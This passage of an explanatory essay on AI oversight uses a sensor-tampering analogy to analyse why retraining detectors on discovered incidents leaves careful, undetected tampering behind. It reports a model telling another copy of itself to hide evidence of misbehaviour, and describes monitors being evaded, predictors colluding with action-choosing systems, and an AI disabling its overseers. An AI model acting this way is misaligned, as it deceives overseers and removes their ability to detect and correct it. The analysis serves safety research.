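Each term on the right is the probability that an incident uses method $j$ and that none of $n-1$ earlier incidents did.

The estimate depends on how people sort the incidents. If ten of the 30 single cases are classed as variations on methods already listed, such as a sapphire copy instead of a glass one, the estimate falls to 10%.

It also assumes that the mix of methods stays the same, but successful retraining would change it. Suppose that, without retraining, 85 of the next 100 incidents would have used known methods and 15 would have used new ones. If retraining prevents 90% of the tampering by known methods and none of the rest, about 8.5 known cases and 15 new ones remain. New methods then account for 64% of incidents, although the total has fallen by more than three-quarters.

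### Why clumsy tampering dominates the records

The 15% applies only to incidents that people discover. A method that nobody can discover never enters the list of 200, so the estimate is the same whether the system has used that method a million times or never. The Good–Turing estimate therefore can't bound the amount of undiscovered tampering or the number of undiscovered methods.

Methods that people discover only rarely are a problem too. Here is an invented example in which careful tampering is much more common than clumsy tampering:

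| Type of tampering | Actual cases | Chance of discovery | Expected discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 220 | 90% | 198 |
| Careful | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

Clumsy tampering makes up 99% of the discoveries but only 10% of the actual cases. If the owner retrains the detector and it then prevents all the clumsy tampering, discoveries fall by 99%, from 200 to 2, while actual tampering falls by only 10%. Actual tampering could fall by even less, because a planner whose clumsy plans are rejected will keep searching and may settle on a careful one.

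Testing a detector on methods held out of its training data doesn't remove this bias, because the owner can hold out only methods that someone has discovered. The detector might do very well on each clumsy method when that method is held out, and still miss the careful ones.

METR is similarly concerned that future models might learn to evade detection, so it could become more worried if they misbehaved much less. It finds the overt misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which this model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR adds that checking whether a model has really improved requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

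Random audits would make the records more representative. The owner would pick good-looking nights at random and inspect each one thoroughly, rather than investigating only suspicious nights, so clumsy and careful tampering would have the same chance of selection. But if one good-looking night in a thousand is fake, finding 200 fakes takes about 200,000 inspections. The audits would also miss any tampering that the inspection can't expose.

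### Failures that leave no time to retrain

The owner can learn from an incident only if they are still in control afterwards. If the first successful use of a new method lets an AI system disable its overseers, nobody will label the case or retrain anything. The earlier calculation, in which the owner could tolerate losing 17 diamonds, does not apply if a single loss can be arbitrarily large.

Roger and colleagues suggest checking dangerous plans before the system carries them out. The overseer would examine the predicted sensor readings, and a detector would look inside the predictor for signs of tampering. None of their techniques requires real readings or carrying out the plan. But checking in advance makes it harder to establish the truth, because no one can inspect the outcome of a plan that hasn't been carried out. The detector must also recognise a new method of tampering before anyone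 has caught an example of it, and labelling after discovery was meant to make that ability unnecessary.

Roger and colleagues also warn that detection might fail just when a system tries to take control, for instance if the predictor colludes with the system that chooses the actions. A low average error rate would then offer little protection. They mention countermeasures but aren't sure these would work.

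Christiano's warning about systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly applies to repeated retraining as well as to better sensors. Each round removes tampering methods that people noticed, so the remaining ones tend to be harder to notice. Meanwhile, incidents become rarer, and the owner has more reason to trust the system with valuable things. If retraining makes incidents 100 times rarer while the loss from each one grows 1,000-fold, the expected loss rises tenfold. The owner could avoid this by keeping the stakes low no matter how good the record looks, but would then give up much of what the system seems able to do.
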